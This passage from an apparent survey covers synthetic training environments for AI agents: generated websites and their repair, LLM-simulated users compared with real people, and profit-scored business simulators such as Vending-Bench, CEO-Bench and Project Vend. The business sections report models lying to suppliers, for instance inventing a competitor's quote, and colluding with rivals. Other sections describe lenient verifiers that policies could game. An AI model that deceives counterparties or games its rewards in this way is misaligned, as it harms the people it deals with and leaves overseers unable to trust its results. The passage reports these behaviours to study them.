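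A harder setting can leave fewer tasks useful for training. On the harder setting, only 10% of the 280 tasks had an average score between 0.3 and 0.8, the range most useful for GRPO, compared with 35% on an easier one.

Noronha and colleagues also ran Agent World Model's method with the same tools. Human reviewers discarded 83 of its 300 tasks, and 90% of the rest were easy for Opus 4.6. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and tasks that are easy for Opus can still be useful for a small model. AutoGym's own training evidence is limited to one 8-billion-parameter model. Its tasks cost about $2 to $4 each to generate.

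### A language model in place of the application

A language model can simulate the clinic's booking system, so nobody has to write code for the appointments or the calendar. When the policy requests free slots, the language model generates fictional ones.

DreamGym, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), trains a model to reason about what an action would change before describing the result. It draws on stored examples of real interactions and creates new tasks that challenge the current policy. One version of Simia, from *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), expands a small set of example attempts into a larger set for a model to imitate. The other version uses invented replies for reinforcement learning.

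Policies trained this way did well in the actual test environments. DreamGym's policies matched those trained in the environments themselves with standard reinforcement learning, and on WebArena they beat every other method in the comparison by over 30%. Open models trained with Simia outperformed GPT-4o and came close to o4-mini on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service conversations. However, DreamGym starts with recordings of real interactions, so its results don't show that a model can create a useful simulation of software it has never encountered.

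Without a database, the model also has to keep its output consistent with everything it has already invented. If it generates a slot for Ms Weber at 10:00 on Tuesday and later lists the clinic as closed on Tuesdays, the contradiction may make the policy fail even if it acted correctly. A state check is impossible because there are no records to inspect, so a model also has to judge success.

Cost is another problem. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, compared several ways of running generated websites:

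| What handles the policy's actions | Agreement with reference behaviour | Tokens per attempt | Attempts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model, for every action | 97.1% | 22,400 | 210 |
| Code, with a language model for changes to stored data | 96.3% | 3,900 | 1,820 |

In the version that uses fewer tokens, code handles scrolling, typing and moving between pages. The language model generates a change only when an action, such as placing an order, alters the database, and code rejects any change that breaks the database's rules. Without this check, agreement fell to 88.2%. Combining code with the language model kept nearly all of the accuracy while using about a sixth of the tokens.

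### What repairing an environment is worth

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how much a policy gains from training on repaired websites. They generated 500 sites in six fields, including shopping, banking and healthcare, each with 15 to 30 pages. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, and only 48.6% of their tasks could be completed.

One task was to buy a wireless mouse for less than $30. The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on its own page. The "add to cart" button changed the page without changing the cart's records, and no button could mark the order as placed. The verifier checked for a placed order, so no attempt could pass.

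The repair process used programs to check links and data, and GPT-4 agents to look for subtler faults. It also searched for a sequence of actions that would complete each task. After about 18 minutes of work per site, 94.8% of tasks could be completed. The figure was 92.9% when measured with a separately written search program and 91.7% when measured by manual replay.

The researchers used 350 of the sites to train small policies with identical settings, and kept the others for tuning and testing. They then tested the policies on three outside benchmarks without further training:

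| Training environments | WebArena (subset) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw websites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired websites, reward only for success | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired websites, with rewards for progress | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The full method gained 6 to 17 points, partly from the rewards for progress. When the policies trained on repaired and raw websites were both rewarded only for success, repair alone added about 2, 8 and 10 points. The two-point difference on WebArena is within the margin of error.

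Zhang and colleagues put defects back into repaired sites one type at a time to find out which matter most. Missing buttons and forms that the policy couldn't reach did the most damage, though they were rarer than placeholder text and implausible values, which were common but did little harm. When they left the search for completable tasks out of the repair process, the policy's success rate on new generated sites fell from 58.7% to 38.5%.

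The benefit could be different for language models. These policies had fewer than 10 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of a small language model, and had no prior training on websites. A language model might recognize a dead button and try another route. Under GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, an impossible task wastes compute but doesn't teach the policy anything false. A verifier that passes wrong answers is more dangerous because it rewards the policy for them.

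*Echoverse* provides some evidence from a language model. A model trained on the lodging site scored 16.2% before a round of repairs to the site and 38.5% after. But the test tasks also changed, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

### Whether adding environments keeps helping

RLVE, a 2025 project, trained a model on up to 400 environments and made each one harder when the model's accuracy in it passed 90%. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites RLVE as evidence that performance rises predictably with the number of environments. It concludes that such gains are roughly log-linear but soon level off if the environments are too similar.

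He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effects of number and variety separately. They defined loss as $L=-\log p$, where $p$ is the success rate on test tasks, and fitted

$$L = K D^{-\alpha}+L_\infty,$$

where $D$ is the amount of one ingredient, such as the number of tasks, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however much of it the trainer adds. Each doubling of $D$ multiplies the removable part of the loss by $2^{-\alpha}$. The last column follows from their estimates of $\alpha$:

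| What the trainer doubles | $\alpha$ | Removable loss eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct worlds, such as new applications or code repositories | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structural variants, such as different tools in the same world | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |
| Starting content in the same environment | 0.07 | 5% |

A second clinic with different patients would count as new content, while a warehouse system would count as a new world. He and colleagues also found that adding tasks had almost no effect when there were few environments. Environments, tasks and attempts ranked in the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training method and field they tested. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the exact values may not hold for leading models.

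*Echoverse* reports similar results. Increasing the example attempts from 6,400 to 20,000 in the same environments barely changed the model's score on one test with live websites (54.8% to 55.6%) and lowered it on another (40.1% to 37.2%). Adding environments kept improving the score on the first test, though the full set had only twelve.

The evidence in *CUA-GYM* that extra practice can't replace variety is weaker than it first appears. With 3,000 example attempts in each case, 80 environments produced only modestly better results than 10. Doubling the attempts from the 80 environments to 6,000 helped considerably more, but the team never tested 6,000 attempts from the original 10.

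*EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns because its models gained more between 50 and 75 environments than between 75 and 85. However, the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain should be smaller even without diminishing returns.

Adding environments can even make a policy worse. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) trained models on images as well as text. As the number of training environments grew to 160, success in unfamiliar environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 and then fell to 23.6%, while success in familiar ones peaked at 66.3% with 40 and then fell to 42.1%. Each environment always supplied 256 training samples, so the declines weren't caused by less practice in each one. Training on a selected mix of environments worked better than training on all of them.

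Together, the studies suggest that the variety of training environments matters more than their number. They don't establish how long the gains last, and none of them tests a leading model on thousands of distinct environments.

### What the generating model leaves out

A model that generates a thousand applications tends to repeat a few familiar kinds, so Agent World Model had to cap the most common categories. Removing near-duplicates doesn't add kinds of work that the model never generated. Real data helps more. *Echoverse* fills its lodging site with 3,700 real listings and its forum with 2.55 million real comments.

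*CompoWorld* (2026) creates varied environments by combining reusable services, such as a calendar or a shop, into larger ones. A library of $n$ services has $\binom{n}{K}$ possible sets of $K$, so 30 services provide 4,060 sets of three. These combinations allow new workflows, but they all draw on the same 30 services. Each service appears in a tenth of the sets, so a fault in one service would affect 406 environments.

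He and colleagues found that training began to deteriorate when generated environments outnumbered real ones by about nine to one. Generated tasks caused problems at about three to one. Agent World Model improved its policies without real environments, so these ratios are not universal limits, but they suggest that generated environments work better as a supplement to real ones.

Generated checks can also be too lenient. The verifier in *Echoverse* ignores changes the task doesn't require, so an agent that stars an email while marking it as read still passes. The same rule would miss the unwanted changes in the headset example. *Fara-1.5* has its judge check that only the intended change was made. *CUA-GYM* checks only the final state, so a policy could delete a document, recreate it and still receive full reward.

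The applications in *CUA-GYM* also leave out login procedures, slow connections, limits on repeated requests and rare server failures. Developers could add these, but a policy trained without them gets no practice at working out whether a payment that timed out went through.

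## Simulated users and the people they stand in for

Code can reproduce a clinic's booking system, but much office work also involves a patient, customer or colleague who answers questions and sometimes gets annoyed. In most simulators a language model plays this person, and one may also play the suppliers and shoppers in a simulated business. The choice of user simulator matters for training because the policy learns to deal with whatever customers the simulator provides.

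### How a language model plays a customer

τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, covers an airline and an online shop. Each task includes a hidden instruction that tells the simulated customer who they are and what they want. In one task, the customer is Daiki Johnson, who wants to return an air purifier and doesn't know the order number. The agent can read the shop's rules and use tools to search and change its database, but it can't see the instruction, so it has to find out what Johnson wants by asking. The two models take turns until the customer ends the conversation. A pass-or-fail state check of the database then sets the reward.

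*MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks. The customer also has tools in these tasks, as in technical support, where people often have to change a setting themselves.

When a conversation leaves no records to check, such as one in which a user wants help with a blog post, a model judge scores it instead. GRPO can use either kind of score, and the update applies only to the agent's messages. But the simulated customer's messages also vary between attempts, so an agent that behaves equally well in two conversations may earn different rewards.

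### 451 people in the simulator's place

Roboticists call the difference between performance in simulation and in reality the sim-to-real gap. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured a similar gap for simulated customers. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task, and then had 31 language models play the same customers. The people and the models all talked to the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

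They combined the results into a likeness index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four of the scores compare how often simulators and people do certain things, such as sending very short messages or expressing doubt. If a behaviour's rate is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

For example, GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people used them in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings the two groups gave the agent afterwards.

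| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Sharing of information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| Likeness index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

The human scores measure how closely different groups of participants resembled one another, so 92.7 is a realistic ceiling. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to it, and its largest shortfall was in style.

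The air purifier task shows the typical differences. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the human customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered in full, polite sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person needed eight. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

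Simulated customers also tolerated mistakes that annoyed people. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking, and the human customer replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologized and asked the agent to add three bags to a booking, even though the agent had just said it was for a different trip.

These habits make the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. With four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, its success rate fell below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the instructions, so a simulator that makes the agent fail more often isn't necessarily more realistic.

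Newer models may make the task even easier. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) reports success rates of 82.4–84.4% with three leading models as customers, compared with 63.6% with people. But its agent ran on GPT-5.5, and the figure for people is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* reused that figure, part of the difference comes from the better agent.

An overall success rate can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of easier tasks and 40% of harder ones with people, but on 80% and 30% with a simulator. If there are as many easier tasks as harder ones, both averages are 55%. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shop tasks. The simulators overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks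 and underestimated it on the hardest ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

Telling the simulator to act more like a person did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and shared less at the start, as people do, but it expressed doubt roughly twice as often as they did. Its likeness index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

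The study's participants were also role-playing, with no real refund at stake. The researchers then used a model to remove conversations in which people followed their instructions poorly. This may have removed some of the confusion that real customers cause, in which case the true gap is larger.

### Satisfied customers and correct records

Simulated customers rated the service more generously than people did. On a three-point question about whether the agent seemed human, GPT-5.1's average was 1.11 points higher than people's. Its ratings were also higher for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower for whether the agent had completed the task. Training a policy on such ratings would reward service that people find robotic.

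An agent can't pass the state check by pleasing the user, but the check's results had little relation to participants' judgments. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. They rated efficiency, smoothness and overall quality nearly the same whether the conversation had passed or failed.

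The check may still have been right in some of those cases. A customer who reads that a refund is on its way has little reason to doubt it, even if the agent refunded the wrong item. Later audits did find mistakes in some of τ-bench's tasks and checks. But even a perfect check of the records would not measure whether the agent asked too many questions, so a trainer who wants correct records and satisfied customers has to reward both.

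### Which behaviours are missing

A simulator could match people's average politeness and still leave out whole groups of users. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 simulators for such omissions. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with AI assistants. A language model extracted the user's goal from each conversation, and every simulator then held a new conversation with that goal.

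Another model described how each real or simulated user behaved, such as how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. A program sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. A cluster with many real users and few simulated ones shows behaviour that the simulator produces too rarely, and a cluster with the opposite balance shows behaviour that it produces too often.

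The researchers summarized the differences in a divergence score, which is zero if real and simulated users are spread across the clusters in the same way. Two groups of real users scored 0.028 against each other on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulators scored 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing, and the closest one on writing had trained on some of the same conversations.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came closest to real users on coding, was good at rejecting proposed solutions and asking for alternatives. It failed to imitate users who write tersely, give orders and treat the exchange as a transaction. It also added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that are rare among real users.

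Using several simulators helps only if they behave differently. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered the divergence on coding to 0.226, but adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to a Gemma model raised it. Many of the 24 simulators behaved similarly, so training with a dozen of them might add little variety.

### Why a better model can be a worse customer

Developers train assistants to be helpful, clear and complete, but real customers often type as little as possible and leave the agent to work out what is missing. A more capable assistant may follow its instructions better and write more fluently without behaving any more like these customers.

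The results of Zhou and colleagues fit this explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on their index and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. Greater general ability reliably went with greater likeness to real users only among OpenAI's models. In the study by Mehri and colleagues, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters behaved more like real users than one with 70 billion. They also found that a small Qwen model was closer to real users on writing tasks before its training as an assistant than after. This is direct evidence for the explanation, but it comes from a single preliminary test.

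However, the two studies rank simulators differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked 27th of 31 in customer service but first of 24 on coding. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, came last in customer service and second on coding. The studies used different tasks and measured different behaviours, so a good likeness score in one setting is weak evidence of a good score in another. For training, a more useful measure is how well a policy trained with the simulator then works with people.

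### Testing the trained assistant on people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. Two model judges scored each conversation, using a summary of the user's goal that the assistant couldn't see.

All the simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The simplest was the unmodified model with instructions to play a user. The second began with a real person's first message, and the third also received a personality trait, such as impatience. The fourth also began with a real first message, but the researchers had trained it on the users' side of real WildChat conversations.

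They tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests with checklists for grading the answers. They also recruited 283 people to write a blog post, story or personal statement with two assistants side by side. For at least five turns, participants chose the better of the two responses, and the conversation continued from that one.

| Simulated user in training | WildBench checklist items met | Wins against untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins against untrained assistant, people |
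|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-playing, real first message and personality | 57.7% | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fitted to real conversations | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

People had no clear preference between the untrained assistant and the one trained with the basic role-playing model. They preferred the assistant trained with the fitted simulator to both, choosing it over the one trained with the role-playing model 57.3% of the time.

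This weakness did not show in the training scores. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored 88.5 out of 100 with that simulator, up from 68.5 before training, but only 72.9 with the fitted simulator. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the role-playing one, which it had not encountered in training. To rule out the possibility that the second assistant's advantage came only from familiarity with the fitted simulator, the researchers built another simulator from later conversations with different AI models. The two assistants scored 73.0 and 82.8 with it. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator therefore revealed the same weakness as the human study, at much lower cost.

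A larger role-playing model didn't help significantly. When newer Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters played the user with a personality, the trained assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of checklist items, compared with 57.7% for the original. With fitted simulators, the assistants' score rose with the simulator's size, from 60.7% at 7 billion parameters to 61.5% at 14 billion and 64.8% at 32 billion. This is probably because a larger model learns the variety of real users more accurately if it has real conversations to learn from, but otherwise only becomes more fluent.

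The fitted simulator's advantage over basic role-play was largest in open-ended work. The share of checklist items met was 12.9 percentage points higher in creative writing and 10.2 points higher in editing, with no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Tasks without answer keys often depend on finding out what the user wants, so realistic simulated users could matter most where other checks are hardest to build. The assistant's code and calculations did not become more accurate, which suggests that it learned to work better with people rather than to solve harder problems.

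In the human study, the basic role-playing model wrote its own first messages while the fitted simulator started from real ones, which may account for part of the difference that people noticed. When both started from real first messages, the assistant paired with the fitted simulator still won 60.0% of comparisons on WildBench against the one paired with the role-playing model. But WildBench's requests also come from WildChat, the collection the simulator was fitted to, which favours that simulator.

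There is less evidence for agents that use tools. Phan and colleagues trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with their own simulator, which they had fitted to human conversations and trained to show difficult behaviours, such as changing requirements midway. The second agent scored higher with all nine simulators that neither had trained with, averaging 29.54 points against 26.10. Phan and colleagues did not test either agent with people.

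### Fitting a simulator to real conversations

Suh and colleagues began with 837,989 WildChat conversations and kept 301,396 after dropping duplicates, non-English conversations and requests that many users had copied and pasted. A language model summarized each user's goal, and they trained the simulator to write the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far.

Logs record what users wrote but not why, so Phan and colleagues added conversations in which people explained their reasons for each message and their reactions to the replies.

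Fitted simulators also tend to stray from the task. If a simulated customer never mentions that the refund should go to a gift card, that omission will make the agent fail the state check. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator with two main rewards, one for conveying the whole goal and one for fooling a program that distinguishes real users from simulated ones. They retrained that program every 25 steps because the simulator had quickly learned to fool a fixed one by writing fewer, longer messages.

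A conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the goal, ended properly, passed basic quality checks and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. The new simulator produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the role of user. Real conversations passed 80.2% of the time. For goals with seven requirements, the new simulator's rate fell to 13%, so it would still be unreliable for complicated requests.

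A simulator trained on general chats may also be poorly suited to customer service. Suh and colleagues point out that τ-bench's customers have specific goals and long instructions, which are not typical of WildChat. This may be why the specially trained simulators did badly in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Companies can train simulators on their own records instead. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) describes a Chinese system that extracted 72,296 customer profiles from recordings of business calls and used 4,000 of them to train a simulated customer.

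Such records contain private information, and Gul and colleagues warn that a simulator trained on them may repeat it. A company could replace names and addresses with invented ones, but an account of an illness or a family dispute can still identify the customer. Gul and colleagues suggest using training methods that protect privacy, or artificial conversations that keep the style of real ones. Artificial conversations would need checking against real users, since the model that writes them could bring back the politeness and completeness that the logs were meant to correct.

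Even a good simulator can become less realistic during training. As the policy improves, it produces replies unlike any in the logs, and the simulator has to extrapolate how a person would respond. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns, though the policy then gets less practice at asking questions that help later in the conversation. The other remedy is to release the improved assistant, collect new conversations and refit the simulator, which brings back some of the work that simulation was supposed to avoid.

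## Simulated businesses scored by profit

In a simulated business, the policy sets prices, orders stock and deals with suppliers over months of simulated time. The verifier then scores it only on the final bank balance. Nobody has to define good decisions in advance, so an unusual strategy earns as much reward as a conventional one that makes the same amount of money.

The best-known example is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), built by Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI models run businesses. It gave models a simulated vending machine to stock and price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini turned a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance because the model misread a delivery schedule. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. Its score is its average final balance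 over five runs.

### Credit for a single decision

One run of Vending-Bench 2 takes about 2,000 turns, according to Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) in the talk *Vending-Bench*. GRPO would give every turn the same advantage because the whole run gets a single reward, so a profitable run would reinforce its bad purchases along with its good ones.

The same model can get very different results from one run to the next. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had each model run a simulated software startup for 500 days, three times with the same random seed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, the mean is $3.8 million and the standard deviation is $5.3 million. Every decision in the successful run would then get an advantage of +1.41 and every decision in the failed runs −0.71,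 even if some decisions in the failed runs were better.

Averaging over many runs would eventually show which choice is better, but slowly. Suppose a better supplier adds $50 to the expected final balance of a vending business, and balances otherwise vary with a standard deviation of $1,000. With $n$ runs for each supplier, the standard error of the difference is $1000\sqrt{2/n}$. Reducing it to $50 takes 800 one-year runs with each supplier, or 1,600 simulated years in total.

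The delay between spending and profit makes the problem harder. In Claude Fable 5's best run of the startup, cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 as the model spent on advertising and product development, then grew to $12.6 million. A reward based on each month's cash would have penalized the early spending. Trainers often discount later rewards, but with a discount of 1% a day, a decision on day 30 would get less than 1% of the credit for cash on day 500.

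A simulator allows a more direct comparison. The trainer can save the company's state on day 100, then run several continuations at one price and several at another. They all share the first 100 days, so earlier decisions no longer add noise. The remaining obstacle is cost. Fable 5's best run cost $265 in model fees, so eight full runs at that rate would cost about $2,100.

CEO-Bench could also provide more frequent rewards by scoring the model's cash forecasts. Each simulated week, the model must forecast its cash four weeks ahead, which would give about 70 scores per run. In the early weeks, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 forecast much more accurately than three weaker models. However, a model rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to avoid risky investments to keep its cash predictable.

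### Suppliers played by language models

In Vending-Bench 2, the model has to find suppliers and negotiate with them by email. Epoch AI lists complications including dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

Language models play the suppliers, so the policy can make any offer and get a relevant reply. Chen and colleagues avoided this design because such a supplier can reward unrealistic promises. For example, a policy might promise to buy 10,000 cans a month for ten years in return for half-price drinks. A real wholesaler would want a contract or a deposit. If the simulated one agrees without either, the discount raises the final balance and the promise costs nothing. Lies can also win discounts. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model inventing a cheaper quote from a competitor.

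Purchase prices have a large effect on profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 negotiated prices about half those Opus 4.8 accepted. Part of a model's score may therefore measure how well it persuades another language model.

### Customers made from equations

CEO-Bench replaces most of these conversations with explicit rules. The policy runs NovaMind, an invented company that sells software subscriptions, and starts with $1 million and no customers. It has 34 tools and a database of 19 tables. The simulator creates customers from 26 groups with different budgets and tastes. The policy can't see these and has to infer them from sales, cancellations, complaints and market research.

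Each customer has a budget $c$, a minimum quality $q_{\min}$ and a maximum $q_{\max}$ that they would ever require. The quality they require at price $C$ is

$$Q(C)=q_{\min}+(q_{\max}-q_{\min})\left[\omega\,\sigma\big(a_L(\tfrac{C}{c}-\theta_L)\big)+(1-\omega)\,\sigma\big(a_R(\tfrac{C}{c}-\theta_R)\big)\right],$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. One curve describes how the customer reacts to low prices and the other how they react to high ones. The values of $\theta$ set where each curve rises, the values of $a$ set how steeply, and $\omega$ sets how much each curve counts. The simulator also puts upper and lower limits on the part in square brackets.

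A customer subscribes if the price is within their budget and the quality they experience is at least $Q(C)$. If several plans qualify, they choose the one that exceeds their requirement by the most. They repeat the comparison on each billing day and cancel if no plan qualifies.

Suppose the firm considering a price rise from $40 to $50 has a customer with a budget of $60 who requires a quality between 40 and 80. If both slopes are 10, the two curves count equally, $\theta_L$ is 0.3 and $\theta_R$ is 0.8 (all invented values), the customer requires a quality of 63.7 at $40 and 71.6 at $50. If they experience a quality of 68, they stay at the old price and leave at the new one.

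The firm could keep this customer at $50 by improving its product from 68 to 73. But competitors can respond by raising customers' requirements by 20–50% of the firm's general improvements. Here that would be 1 to 2.5 points, so the customer would require between 72.6 and 74.1 and might still leave. Improvements aimed at a single group of customers are harder to copy. Outages, slow support and advertisements inside the product lower the quality that customers experience.

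Negotiations with large companies follow a formula too. If the product is worth at most $100 to a buyer who first counters with $60, the buyer might then offer $80 and later $90. The $100 limit depends on the buyer's budget and the product's quality, so promises don't change it.

The rules prevent the policy from getting a discount through persuasion, but they leave out much of what a founder does. The simulator represents the product only as a quality score because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to evaluate ideas for changing it. It also omits fundraising, security and legal compliance.

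### Opposite rankings on the two simulators

Chen and colleagues compared models by their best run out of three, but the Vending-Bench 2 figures below are averages. The figures for the two Opus models come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and use the reasoning setting on which each model did better.

| Strategy | Vending-Bench 2, final balance | CEO-Bench, best final balance |
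|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $70,620 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,399,209 |
| Claude Fable 5 | About $5,700 | $12,630,078 |
| Good human strategy (Andon Labs' estimate) | About $63,000 | – |
| Fixed rules | – | $15,756,408 |

The three models rank in opposite orders on the two tests, probably because Vending-Bench 2 depends heavily on negotiating and avoiding fraud, while CEO-Bench depends more on analysing data and investing early. Profit in one simulated business is therefore weak evidence of skill at running another. Each model also went bankrupt in one of its CEO-Bench runs, so the CEO-Bench figures make the models look more reliable than they were.

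Of the 16 models Chen and colleagues tested, only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with. Four models went bankrupt every time. None did as well as a simple program that follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model. The program sells three plans at $12, $25 and $55, adjusts its computing capacity to demand, and concentrates on one customer group. It spends $6,000 a day on improvements for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising.

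The comparison favours the program in two ways. Chen and colleagues chose it as the best of 24 versions they tried on the same random seed as the models. It also puts its advertising in the most effective channel, which it reads from a table inside the simulator that the models can't see. The result shows that a steady, simple strategy can make a lot of money in CEO-Bench, but not that someone without this inside information could have written rules that beat the models.

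Chen and colleagues loosely estimate the maximum profit at $2.2 billion, so far larger profits may be possible. The models in these tests date from July 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may outperform the fixed rules.

The most recent vending scores come from a version in which models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Rivals change how much each machine can earn, so this figure isn't comparable with single-player scores.

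### The business training that Opus 4.8 lacked

Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2 but did better on nearly all of Anthropic's other evaluations, so Andon Labs suspected a fault in the benchmark. Petersson attributes the drop to a change described in Anthropic's system card, which says Anthropic removed a part of training meant to build business skills. That part reportedly also covered robustness against adversarial agents, and Anthropic removed it because it had contributed to misbehaviour.

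The system card gives the scores at two levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | 27% |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | 73% |

The way Opus 4.8 lost money fits this explanation. Andon Labs found that it sent about 30 times as much cash to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, negotiated worse prices, and often left its machine mostly empty.

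Memory problems may explain roughly a third of the fall at the Max setting. On Max, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its record of past events more than twice as often and may have lost useful details. Opus 4.8 on High used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 on Max, and the gap between them was $5,150, about a third less than the $7,945 gap when both ran on Max.

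This is the closest thing here to evidence that business training raises simulated profits, since both benchmarks test finished models. Stronger evidence would require comparing two copies of the same model, trained with and without the business component. Andon Labs also saw much less deception from Opus 4.8, so the removed training may have raised profits partly by encouraging dishonest tactics.

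### Project Vend

Researchers can check the simulations against real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, but Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. Claude also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When an employee pointed out that 99% of its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claude announced that it would end discount codes, then offered them again within days.

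An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had usually made a profit in the first Vending-Bench, so success in the simulator did not guarantee success in a real shop. One difference was that Anthropic's staff enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper. The problems extended beyond that office. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines with total sales of more than $14,000, and none of the models running them made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from people.

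Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a more successful phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The new shopkeeper could see what each item had cost, track its customers and compare suppliers in a web browser. Its instructions also required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic considers one of the most useful changes.

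Anthropic also added a second Claude agent to act as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic suspects that profits rose in spite of the executive.

So many things changed between the phases that the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. Even the customers behaved differently, since staff grew tired of asking for discounts, though they also found new ways to cause trouble. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. The designer of a simulated shop is unlikely to include such a law.

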